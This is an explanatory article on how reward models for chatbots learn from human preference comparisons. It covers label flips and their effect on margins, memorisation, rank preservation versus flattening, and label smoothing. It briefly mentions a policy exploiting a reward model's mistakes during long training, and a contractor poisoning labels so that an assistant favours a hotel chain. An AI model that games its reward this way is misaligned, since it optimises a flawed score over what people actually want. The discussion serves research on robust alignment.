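# Label smoothing, data augmentation and related defences against noisy human comparisons

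## How reward models learn from comparisons, and how labels go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system, most often a chatbot's reply, by how much people would like it. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. The reward model learns from many thousands of these picks, and developers then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

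Some comparison labels are wrong because annotators get tired, misread, guess or occasionally cheat. Researchers now address these errors with remedies from older research on classifiers with noisy labels, including label smoothing, data augmentation, loss correction and robust losses. Some of these remedies can recover people's true preferences, others only keep the replies in the right order, and some only move all the scores closer together.

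### From a comparison to a score

A comparison consists of two responses or behaviours and a label that records which one an annotator preferred. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Contractors could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, and they spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. For language models, the usual unit is a prompt with two replies. Labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

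The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number. To train that number on pairs, one needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives A an even chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. No finite margin gives 100%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Only the margin matters, so adding ten points to every reply's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the formula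 is popular because it gives a simple loss, and that it does not capture every source of variation in people's preferences.

The reward model is trained with the logistic loss, −log σ(m), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, and the label favours A. The margin m is 1, the predicted probability of the label is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the label favoured B instead, the margin would be −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Training pushes the margin towards the label with a strength equal to one minus the label's predicted probability, which is 0.269 when the label favours A and 0.731 when it favours B. The label that disagrees with the model's ranking therefore pushes nearly three times as hard, and this ratio increases as the gap between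 the two scores grows.

### What the reward is for

The policy is the model trained using the reward model's scores. It is trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it was trained on.

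The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). The size of a margin therefore matters as well as its sign. With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7, and a margin of 3 by about 400.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the reply to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this implicit reward into the same logistic loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Wrong labels therefore affect the logistic loss in DPO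 just as they do in reward-model training.

### A minority answer need not be an error

If 1,000 annotators judged the earlier pair with a margin of 1 and behaved as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, about 731 would choose A and 269 would choose B, and nobody would have made a mistake. People differ, and the same person may choose differently on different days. InstructGPT's labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

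Labels can also be recorded wrongly. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines the flip rate ε as the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the true one, and assumes it is below one half, since at one half the labels would carry no information. If ε is 10%, 73 of the 731 votes for A are recorded as votes for B, and 27 of the 269 votes for B are recorded as votes for A. The dataset then has 315 labels for B, of which 242 are correctly recorded. Reversing every label for B, the worse reply, would fix the 73 errors but also overturn those 242 correct labels.

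Honest disagreement becomes rarer as the difference in reward between two replies (the margin) grows, whereas accidental errors are equally likely at any margin. At a margin of 5, fewer than 1% of Bradley–Terry annotators choose the weaker reply. Christiano and colleagues accounted for accidental errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This amounts to a flip rate of 5%, since half of all random answers are correct.

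*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, tested two kinds of labelling error separately. One teacher sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, while another always identified the better clip but reported the wrong one 10% of the time. Learning algorithms often performed poorly with either teacher. Teachers that marked near-ties as ties did not cause this problem, and on a hard walking task their labels were more useful than those from teachers that had to pick a winner in every pair.

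Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, make the same distinction in theory. Their "ε-mislabeled" data contain flipped labels. Their "ω-uncertain" data contain labels drawn with probability σ(margin/ω), so a larger ω moves every choice closer to 50/50. At ω = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and calling it noise is a matter of taste. Their guarantees are almost the same for both kinds of data, but they cover only how often the trained model ranks a new pair correctly, so someone who needs the margins themselves cannot treat the two kinds as interchangeable.

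### Kinds of noise

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One reply gives a full paragraph of sensible advice, and the other only remarks that this is a tough one. The annotator chose the second. The average margin is −5.86, which means the models on average scored the annotator's choice lower. The models can be wrong too, since they learned from the same labels, but it is hard to agree with the annotator here.

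Other pairs are ambiguous. When another user wants help with an outdoor running routine, one reply asks what kind of running and the other asks what kind of programme. The average margin between them is 0.0027. Careful people would split evenly, and neither label is wrong, but such pairs are still a problem because they teach the reward model so little. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated them by moving the true preference probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 for a growing share of the data, and the learned rewards led to worse choices as the share rose. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes from its simulations that flipped labels on close calls also can't be corrected, though flipping a label on an evenly split pair leaves both labels equally likely.

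Under uniform noise, every comparison has the same chance of having its label flipped. In a third HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a singer's home address. One reply refuses and the other gives an address, and the average margin is 9.16 in favour of refusing. If an annotator means to choose the refusal but hits the wrong key, the flip counts as uniform noise, provided the same slip is just as likely on the running question.

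Noise can also favour one side. Suppose a bored annotator comparing two news summaries side by side tends to click on the left one. The label is then wrong 20% of the time when the better summary is on the right, but only 5% of the time when it is on the left. If the software shuffles the positions, this averages out to a uniform flip rate of 12.5%. If the newer model's summaries always appear on the left, the bias consistently favours the newer model.

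With pair-dependent noise, the flip rate depends on what the two replies contain. Suppose a user asks a tax question and gets one short, correct answer and one long, confident, wrong one. A hurried annotator mistakes length for quality and prefers the wrong answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats this kind of noise as the realistic case and ties the probability of a flip to the content of the replies and the relation between them. Uniform errors largely cancel out in a big dataset, at least in their effect on the ranking, but if the errors consistently favour length, the reward model learns to score long answers higher.

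Adversarial flips come from someone who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. A contractor who wants a travel assistant to recommend a certain hotel chain could reverse only the labels where the reply naming the chain had lost. The overall flip rate might then be tiny, so it is a poor measure of the danger.

### Why hard labels end in memorisation

A hard label sets the target probability at exactly 1 or 0, and under the Bradley–Terry model only an infinite margin can produce a 1. The logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.313 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear model can get every training label right, no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent, the standard training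 procedure, drives every margin to infinity. The margins grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles them.

A large network can fit every label in its training set, even when some are wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced a growing share of the labels in a set of small images with random ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while their error on new images rose to that of guessing. Standard regularisers, which are meant to prevent overfitting, mostly failed to stop this.

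Suppose people agree on a set of similar pairs, but 10% of the labels are wrong. As long as the network treats the pairs alike, the wrong labels counteract the right ones and the margin settles at about 2.2. But a flexible network can lower the loss further by learning features that distinguish the mislabelled pairs, such as a typo or an odd phrase, and giving those pairs a margin of the opposite sign. The labels then no longer limit the size of the margin in either group.

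Networks may often learn the clean labels before the wrong ones, in which case stopping training early would solve the problem. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse on arithmetic tasks, where networks memorised the wrong labels faster from the first passes over the data.

Honest labels also cause problems when each pair has only one or two. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair on which 80% of people prefer A. The true margin is 1.4, but a single label for A makes the preference look certain, and even three annotators would all choose A about half the time. Fitting such unanimous labels exactly requires an infinite margin, and the best policy then never produces B, however strong the KL penalty. Separate reward models suffer less in practice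 because developers stop or regularise their training long before the margins get that far, a protection that DPO lacks.

Reward models can overfit quickly, and wrong labels can make them less accurate. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single pass when its developers shuffled all the comparisons together, and they fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt at once. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in the reward model's performance on a second pass over the same data. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped labels at random and tested ordinary reward models on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. With the carefully curated Skywork comparisons, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4% at a flip rate of 20%, and to 60.6% at 40%. With HH-RLHF, accuracy started at 66.5% and fell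 only two points in all, probably in part because that dataset was already noisy.

Reward models memorise some wrong labels, but they memorise easy pairs more. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data and compared its predictions for each pair when the pair was in the training set and when it was not. The model largely memorised pairs where the annotator's preference was strong and it could safely push the margin up, as one would expect from a loss that always rewards a larger margin. For one of the two datasets, the training objective also used the strength of the preference, which may account for part of the effect, but the other dataset showed it too.

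The four families of defence act at different points in this process. Label smoothing replaces the target 1 with 1 − s and the target 0 with s, for some small rate s, which gives every pair a finite best margin. Mixup, a form of data augmentation, trains on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, which makes single examples harder to memorise. Loss correction uses a transition matrix, which lists the probability of each recorded label given each true label, to alter the loss so that noisy data lead to the solution that clean data would have given. Robust losses replace the logistic loss and limit how much any one pair can influence training when its label contradicts the rest of what the network has learned.

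## Recovering preferences, keeping the ranking, or flattening the reward

A defence against wrong labels can do well by one standard and badly by another, so the standards need to be exact. For two replies A and B to the same prompt, let Δ be the true margin and Δ̂ the margin the trained reward model assigns.

### Three outcomes and how to detect them

Recovery means that the learned reward difference Δ̂ equals the true difference Δ for every pair of replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to learning the true preference probabilities. Rank preservation means only that Δ̂ has the same sign as Δ. Flattening means that Δ̂ is closer to zero than Δ is. A flattened reward can still rank replies correctly. If three replies have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the model learns 0.4, 0.2 and 0, every pair is in the right order, but the model predicts that the better of two adjacent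 replies will be preferred 55% of the time, when the true rate is 88%.

A reward model can miss the true margins by a fair amount and still get the ranking right. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note that a pair stays in the right order as long as the error in its margin is smaller than the margin itself. An error of 2 can't reverse a pair with a margin of 3, but an error slightly above 0.1 can reverse a pair with a margin of 0.1, so the model usually misorders near-ties first.

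The usual check for recovery is calibration. Among pairs where the model gives A an 80% chance, people should choose A about 80% of the time. A model that fails this test has not recovered the preferences, but passing is only weak evidence that it has. If replies are assigned to A and B at random, a model that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing. Margin error, the typical size of Δ̂ − Δ, is a more direct measure. It requires the true rewards, so researchers can compute it only in simulations or when another model provides the preferences in place of a human.

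Most reward-model benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Accuracy measures the ranking but cannot detect flattening, because multiplying every reward by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Detecting flattening requires comparing the average size of the margins on a fixed set of pairs with that of the true margins or, if those are unavailable, with that of a model trained without the defence.

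A large average margin doesn't show that a reward model ranks replies well. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on several public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general collection of chatbot prompts and replies. The model trained on HH-RLHF had an average margin of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. The model trained on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, had a smaller average margin, 8.8, but a higher accuracy, 78.4%, probably because its training comparisons covered more of the material in the test set.

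Wrong labels in the test set distort these measurements too. If a model agrees with a fraction a of the clean labels, it agrees with ε + (1 − 2ε)a of the labels after uniform flips at rate ε. At a flip rate of 20%, a model that matches every clean label scores 80%, and one that matches 90% of them scores 74%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The effect on calibration is worse, because a model that has learned the flips looks perfectly calibrated on test labels with the same flips, while a model that has recovered the true preferences looks overconfident.

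### What uniform flips do to a preference

Let p be the true probability that people prefer A to B. A recorded label can favour A in two ways: the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The probability p̃ of a recorded label for A is therefore

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so uniform flips pull every probability towards one half by the same factor. If ε is below one half, the majority still prefers the same response.

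Flipped labels make the majority preference harder to detect. For two replies of nearly equal quality, finding out which one people prefer takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, that is 2.8 times as many.

Label noise distorts the margins more than the majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Since p̃ cannot exceed 1 − ε, the log-odds of the noisy labels cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), however strong the true preference. This cap is 4.60 at a flip rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 1.39 at 20%. The next table gives the margin that best fits the noisy labels on a single pair, with unlimited data.

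| True margin | Fitted margin, 5% flips | Fitted margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 1.39 |

Label flips shrink strong preferences the most. Very small margins shrink by the factor 1 − 2ε, so at a flip rate ε of 20% they keep about 60% of their size, while a margin of 8 keeps only 17%. At that flip rate, margins of 4 and 8 have true odds of 55 to 1 and about 3,000 to 1, but the odds in the noisy labels are 3.7 to 1 and 4.0 to 1.

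Chowdhury and colleagues describe this shift in the log-odds as a bias, and more data does not remove it. We also cannot detect it from the labels on a single pair. If 79% of those labels favour A, the true margin may be 1.32 with no flips, or 4 with a flip rate of 20%.

### Three replies that no longer fit together

With more than one pair, the flips can be detected because the noisy log-odds don't add up across pairs as the true ones do. Suppose replies A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the flip rate is 20%. People prefer A to B with probability σ(2) = 0.881, so the noisy labels favour A with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.728, which gives log-odds of 0.99. B and C have the same true margin, so their noisy log-odds are also 0.99. For A and C, the true probability is σ(4) = 0.982 and the noisy probability is 0.789, which gives log-odds of 1.32 rather than the 1.98 obtained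 by adding the other two.

The margin r(A) − r(C) must equal the sum of r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C). If those two margins are each 0.99, the margin between A and C must be 1.97 (the sum before rounding), but the labels imply 1.32. No three rewards fit all three margins. Uniform flips have therefore turned labels from annotators who each followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly into data that no Bradley–Terry model fits exactly.

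Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the logistic loss on such data yields the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to those in the data, measured by average KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If all the pairs appear equally often, the best compromise gives each neighbouring pair a margin of 0.79 and the outer pair 1.58. The model then predicts 69% for neighbours (73% in the labels) and 83% for the outer pair (79% in the labels). The neighbouring margins fall to 0.66 if nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, with the few others split evenly, and rise to 0.99 if A and C are rarely compared. The fitted margins therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected as well as on the people who judged them.

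More data does not remove the misfit. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could fit them exactly, but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards came about equally close to that best fit in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones.

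### When the order survives the misfit

In the example, the fitted rewards still rank A above B and B above C. This is expected when all pairs appear equally often. At the best fit, each reply's expected number of wins under the model equals its number of wins in the data. A reply with a higher true reward wins more often against every common opponent, even with uniform flips. It therefore has more wins in total, and the model can match that total only by giving it a higher score.

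Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their average probability of winning, whatever process produced the labels. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Uniform flips at rate ε turn an average win probability of w into ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

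Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and to data in which some replies appear more often than others, provided that both replies in a pair come from the same distribution. The learned ranking then follows each reply's win rate against replies from that distribution. If everyone shares one reward function, this ranking matches the order of the true rewards, with or without uniform label flips.

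Uniform flips may no longer preserve the ranking when different replies face different opponents. With only three replies, they cannot reverse the fitted order under any mix of pair counts, but with four they can. Add a reply D with a true reward of 6 to the example. Annotators compare D only with C, the worst reply, and otherwise compare A with B and B with C. Clean labels would recover rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0 for D, A, B and C. With 20% flips, D's margin over C is 1.38, just below the cap, while A's margin over C is the sum of two steps of about 0.99, or 1.97. The model therefore ranks A above D, although D is the best reply. A company could run into this if it compared earlier versions of its chatbot step by step but tested the newest only against an old baseline. A handful of direct comparisons between A and D would not outweigh thousands of the others.

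Uneven numbers of comparisons can reverse a ranking without any wrong labels if the model is too rigid to represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, and raising the first response's implicit reward lowers the second's by the same amount and leaves the third's unchanged. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first to match them, and the second, which is the best, drops to the bottom. The average true reward ends up lower than before training. A defence against flipped labels would not help, because the labels are clean and unlimited in number. Real language models have billions of parameters, though still far fewer than there are possible replies.

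These results also don't guarantee that the ranking is preserved when people want different things. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, one of which strongly prefers the first of three responses and the other the second. Nobody makes a labelling error beyond ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes the top-ranked response from the second to the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons include no information about who made them, no method can always identify the response with the highest average reward across people. For such data, recovery can only mean recovering the population's preference probabilities.

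### What flattening costs

Whether flattening matters depends on how developers use the reward. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n replies and the developer's system returns the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same winner, so only the ranking matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n selection, however flat its scores are.

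An imperfect ranking does less harm when the best reply is far ahead of the rest. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* bounds the true reward lost by picking the top-scoring reply. In general, the bound is a constant times the cube root of the mean squared error in the rewards. As people's preference for the best reply becomes clearer, the exponent rises from one third towards one. For a mean squared error of 0.001, the bound then falls from 0.1 times a constant to nearly 0.001 times a constant.

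Under a KL penalty, the size of the margins matters too. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward times some factor c below one. The developer then maximises c times the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is equivalent to maximising the average true reward with a penalty of β/c. Uniform shrinkage therefore acts like a larger penalty, and a developer who tunes β will cancel it even without knowing about it.

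The example with A, B and C happens to work this way because both neighbouring margins shrink from 2 to 0.79. If the reference policy gives each reply with probability one third, the average true reward is 2. With β at 1, training on the true rewards raises that average to 3.70, while training on the flattened rewards raises it to only 2.96. Lowering β to 0.40 when training on the flattened rewards brings the average up to about 3.70.

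No single β can correct uneven shrinkage, which is the normal case because uniform flips always shrink large margins by a greater share than small ones. Consider a prompt on which two replies differ slightly in style, with a true margin of 1, and another on which one of two replies is dangerous, with a true margin of 8. At a flip rate of 20%, the fitted margins are 0.57 and 1.39. With β = 1, training on the true rewards would multiply the odds of the safe reply by about 3,000, but training on the fitted rewards multiplies them by only 4. Cutting β to 0.17 restores the safe reply's advantage, but it also multiplies the odds of the reply with the better style by 27, instead of the 2.7 that the true rewards would give at β = 1.

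### A guarantee of improvement

A learned reward that preserves only the ranking of responses can still improve a policy under a KL penalty. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call a learned reward rank-preserving if, whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. They prove that the best KL-penalised policy for any such reward has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, at least two of which differ in true reward, and a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability.

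The trained policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight proportional to e^(r̂/β), where r̂ is the learned reward, so responses with a higher learned reward get larger weights. Because the weights average to one under the reference policy, the gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under that policy, between the true reward and the weight. Rank preservation ensures that the two rise together, so the covariance is positive. For DPO, the weight is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, and the same argument applies.

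The theorem guarantees an improvement on the reference policy, which can be far from the best policy. If the model learns rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for A, B and C, it ranks them correctly, but with β = 1 the average true reward rises only from 2 to 2.013.

Margins that are too large also satisfy the theorem, because its comparison leaves out the KL penalty. Suppose the true rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a model that has overfitted hard labels learns 20, 10 and 0. The trained policy gives A almost every time. The average true reward doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 1.1. With β = 1, the developer's objective, true reward minus the KL penalty, falls from 0.1 to −0.9, so leaving the policy untrained would have been better.

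The condition is also stricter than high accuracy, so a model that ranks 99% of pairs correctly does not meet it. If the reference policy nearly always gives one of two replies, and the model ranks those two in the wrong order, training can lower the average true reward.

Nishimori and colleagues find that, on clean data, the logistic and squared losses can recover the preference probabilities, while the hinge loss and all symmetric losses keep only the order. Their proof that the logistic loss keeps at least the order requires every pair to reach its own best margin at the same time. This is possible with clean Bradley–Terry data but may not be with flipped labels, as the case of reply D shows.

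### Flat rewards and slow training

The discussion so far concerns the best policy for a given reward, which training may take a long time to reach. Razin and colleagues find that how fast the average reward rises depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the current policy's replies to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such replies, so it depends mostly on the replies that the policy is likely to give. A reward model can therefore have large margins on a benchmark but almost none between those likely replies, where margins matter for training.

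Policy-gradient methods, the standard way to train a policy on a reward model, raise the probability of replies that score above the policy's average and lower the rest. The size of each change depends on the distance from that average, so updates are small when all the likely replies score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the learned one.

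A reward model can rank every reply correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the replies the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues also construct a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but still trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good reply far above all the others. They prove both results for an idealised policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible reply.

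Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained several reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the comparisons used replies from the policy itself. They also built a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by squeezing the true reward's values together without changing their order. Before training the policy, they put all the rewards on the same scale so that a difference in units could not affect the result.

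The flat reward had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the trained reward models. The trained models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own replies correctly, but they raised the true reward much faster than the flat reward, which was perfectly accurate. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy, averaged over the policy's replies and those in the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The slow progress under the flat reward is a more reliable result than these correlations, which are based on only a handful of reward models. The researchers designed one of those models to be both accurate and flat, which partly explains the negative correlation for accuracy.

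For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training on an inaccurate reward, the true reward levelled off sooner, and it sometimes fell as the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models. The reward model that most improved the true reward varied by language model. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

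None of these reward models learned from flipped labels, so the results apply to noisy comparisons only insofar as flips or a defence change the margins. If either shrinks every margin by the same factor c, the variance falls by c², and rescaling the rewards restores it. The cap on log-odds instead shrinks the widest margins most. Where the policy's likely replies are close in quality, their margins shrink least, and after rescaling they may be larger than under the true reward. Uniform flips therefore need not slow training. A defence that pushed the margins among likely replies towards zero and left the rest unchanged would slow it, even with every pair in the right order.

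## Label smoothing

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing for image classifiers in 2016. For comparisons, it lowers the recorded winner's target probability from 1 to 1 − s, with s typically around 0.05 or 0.1. It takes almost no effort to add, and developers don't need to know which labels are wrong.

### The smoothed loss and its best margin

Let m again be the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. The smoothed loss is

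−(1 − s) log σ(m) − s log σ(−m)

The first term is the ordinary logistic loss with weight 1 − s. The second is the loss for the opposite label, with weight s. The slope of the sum is σ(m) − (1 − s), so the loss falls until the predicted probability reaches 1 − s and rises after that. The best margin is therefore

m* = log((1 − s)/s)

This is 2.94 for s = 0.05, 2.20 for s = 0.1 and 1.39 for s = 0.2.

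*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smoothed loss equals −log σ(m) + s·m, where m is the margin. This follows from the identity log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m. Smoothing therefore adds a penalty proportional to the margin, which pushes against every label with constant strength s.

That constant push affects right and wrong labels very differently. Suppose s = 0.05 and the model ranks two pairs correctly, each by a margin of 3. If the first pair's label is right, the ordinary loss pushes the margin up with strength 0.047, and smoothing turns this into a slight pull back. If the second pair's label is wrong, the ordinary loss pushes the margin down with strength 0.953, and smoothing only reduces this to 0.903. Smoothing limits how far the model can fit any label, but a wrong label keeps nearly all its influence.

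### Smoothing labels that are already noisy

If a share p̃ of the labels on a pair favour A, smoothing makes the average target s + (1 − 2s)p̃. This is the formula for uniform flips with s in place of ε, so on average smoothing has the same effect as reversing a further share s of the labels at random. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues made this point about classifiers in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020) and noted that smoothing therefore seems to make the noise worse.

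In the example with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, flipping 20% of the comparisons cuts the margins between neighbours from 2 to 0.99 and the margin between A and C from 4 to 1.32. Smoothing with s = 0.2 cuts them further, to 0.56 and 0.72. Two margins of 0.56 still don't add up to 0.72, so no set of rewards fits all three margins. If all pairs are equally common, the best compromise gives each neighbouring pair a margin of 0.43, down from 0.79 without smoothing.

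When s is below one half, smoothing does not change which reply is preferred in any single pair. But it can reverse the overall ranking, as flips can, even when every label is clean. In the earlier example, annotators compared the best reply, D, only with the worst one, and flipping 20% of the labels put A above D. Smoothing clean labels with s = 0.2 gives the same average targets and therefore the same wrong order.

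Undoing flips at rate ε requires a negative smoothing rate, −ε/(1 − 2ε). For 20% flips this is −1/3, which gives targets of 1.33 and −0.33. One standard loss correction is equivalent to this negative smoothing. Lukasik and colleagues observed that ordinary smoothing works in the opposite direction to such a correction, yet in their experiments it was competitive with loss correction on noisy labels.

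### Why it can still help with few labels

Label smoothing matches random flips only on average. Actual flips make it harder to tell which reply the majority prefers, but smoothing doesn't, because it shrinks the random variation in the labels by the same factor as the signal.

Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, so the labels scatter widely around the ideal targets. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. The ideal target is 0.8, but a hard label sets it to 1 or 0, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. With s = 0.32, the target is either 0.68 or 0.32, and the error falls to 0.058. The average target also falls from 0.8 to 0.61, so smoothing reduces the scatter but adds bias.

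Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derive the best smoothing rate for a single label. If p is the true preference probability, a rate of 2p(1 − p) minimises the expected squared error in the training gradient. This rate is 0 for a unanimous preference, 0.32 for an 80/20 one and 0.5 for an even split. To get the gradient exactly right as often as possible, the best rate is instead the smaller of p and 1 − p. For an 80/20 preference that is 0.2, which sets the target to the true probability of 0.8 whenever the label agrees with the majority.

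These rates are much too high when there are many labels, because averaging over labels reduces the scatter but not the bias. In the same squared-error calculation for an 80/20 preference, the best rate drops from 32% with one label to 7.5% with ten and under 1% with a hundred. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches. In a neural network, labels on similar pairs also count to some extent as repeated labels on the same pair. The right rate therefore depends on how widely the network generalises from each example, which is hard to know in advance.

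Smoothing also limits the damage from memorisation. With s = 0.05, the margin on a memorised wrong label stops at 2.94 instead of growing without limit.

### From simulated robots to language models

Early work on learning from preferences in games and simulated robotics used the soft label 0.9y + 0.05, where y is the hard label. This is smoothing with s = 0.05. Lee and colleagues, who built the B-Pref benchmark, credit the formula to Christiano and colleagues and to a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues.

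Christiano and colleagues modelled the annotator as having a 10% chance of answering at random. This changes the prediction for a margin m to 0.9σ(m) + 0.05 and leaves the label unchanged, whereas label smoothing applies the same adjustment to the label. With 5% of labels flipped and plenty of data, a true margin of 4 is estimated as 4 if the prediction is adjusted, and as 2.10 if the label is. Adjusting the prediction was an early form of loss correction.

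B-Pref tested smoothing directly against wrong labels by training a simulated walking robot on 500 answers from the teacher that reports the wrong clip 10% of the time, with and without the soft label. The gains from smoothing were marginal over five runs. Lee and colleagues concluded that it was not effective against corrupted labels and suggested trying other regularisers, such as weight decay. The test covers only one task, one flip rate and one smoothing rate, but the result is what we would expect from the theory. The wrong labels kept nearly all their influence, and smaller margins do little to help a robot learn which movements are better.

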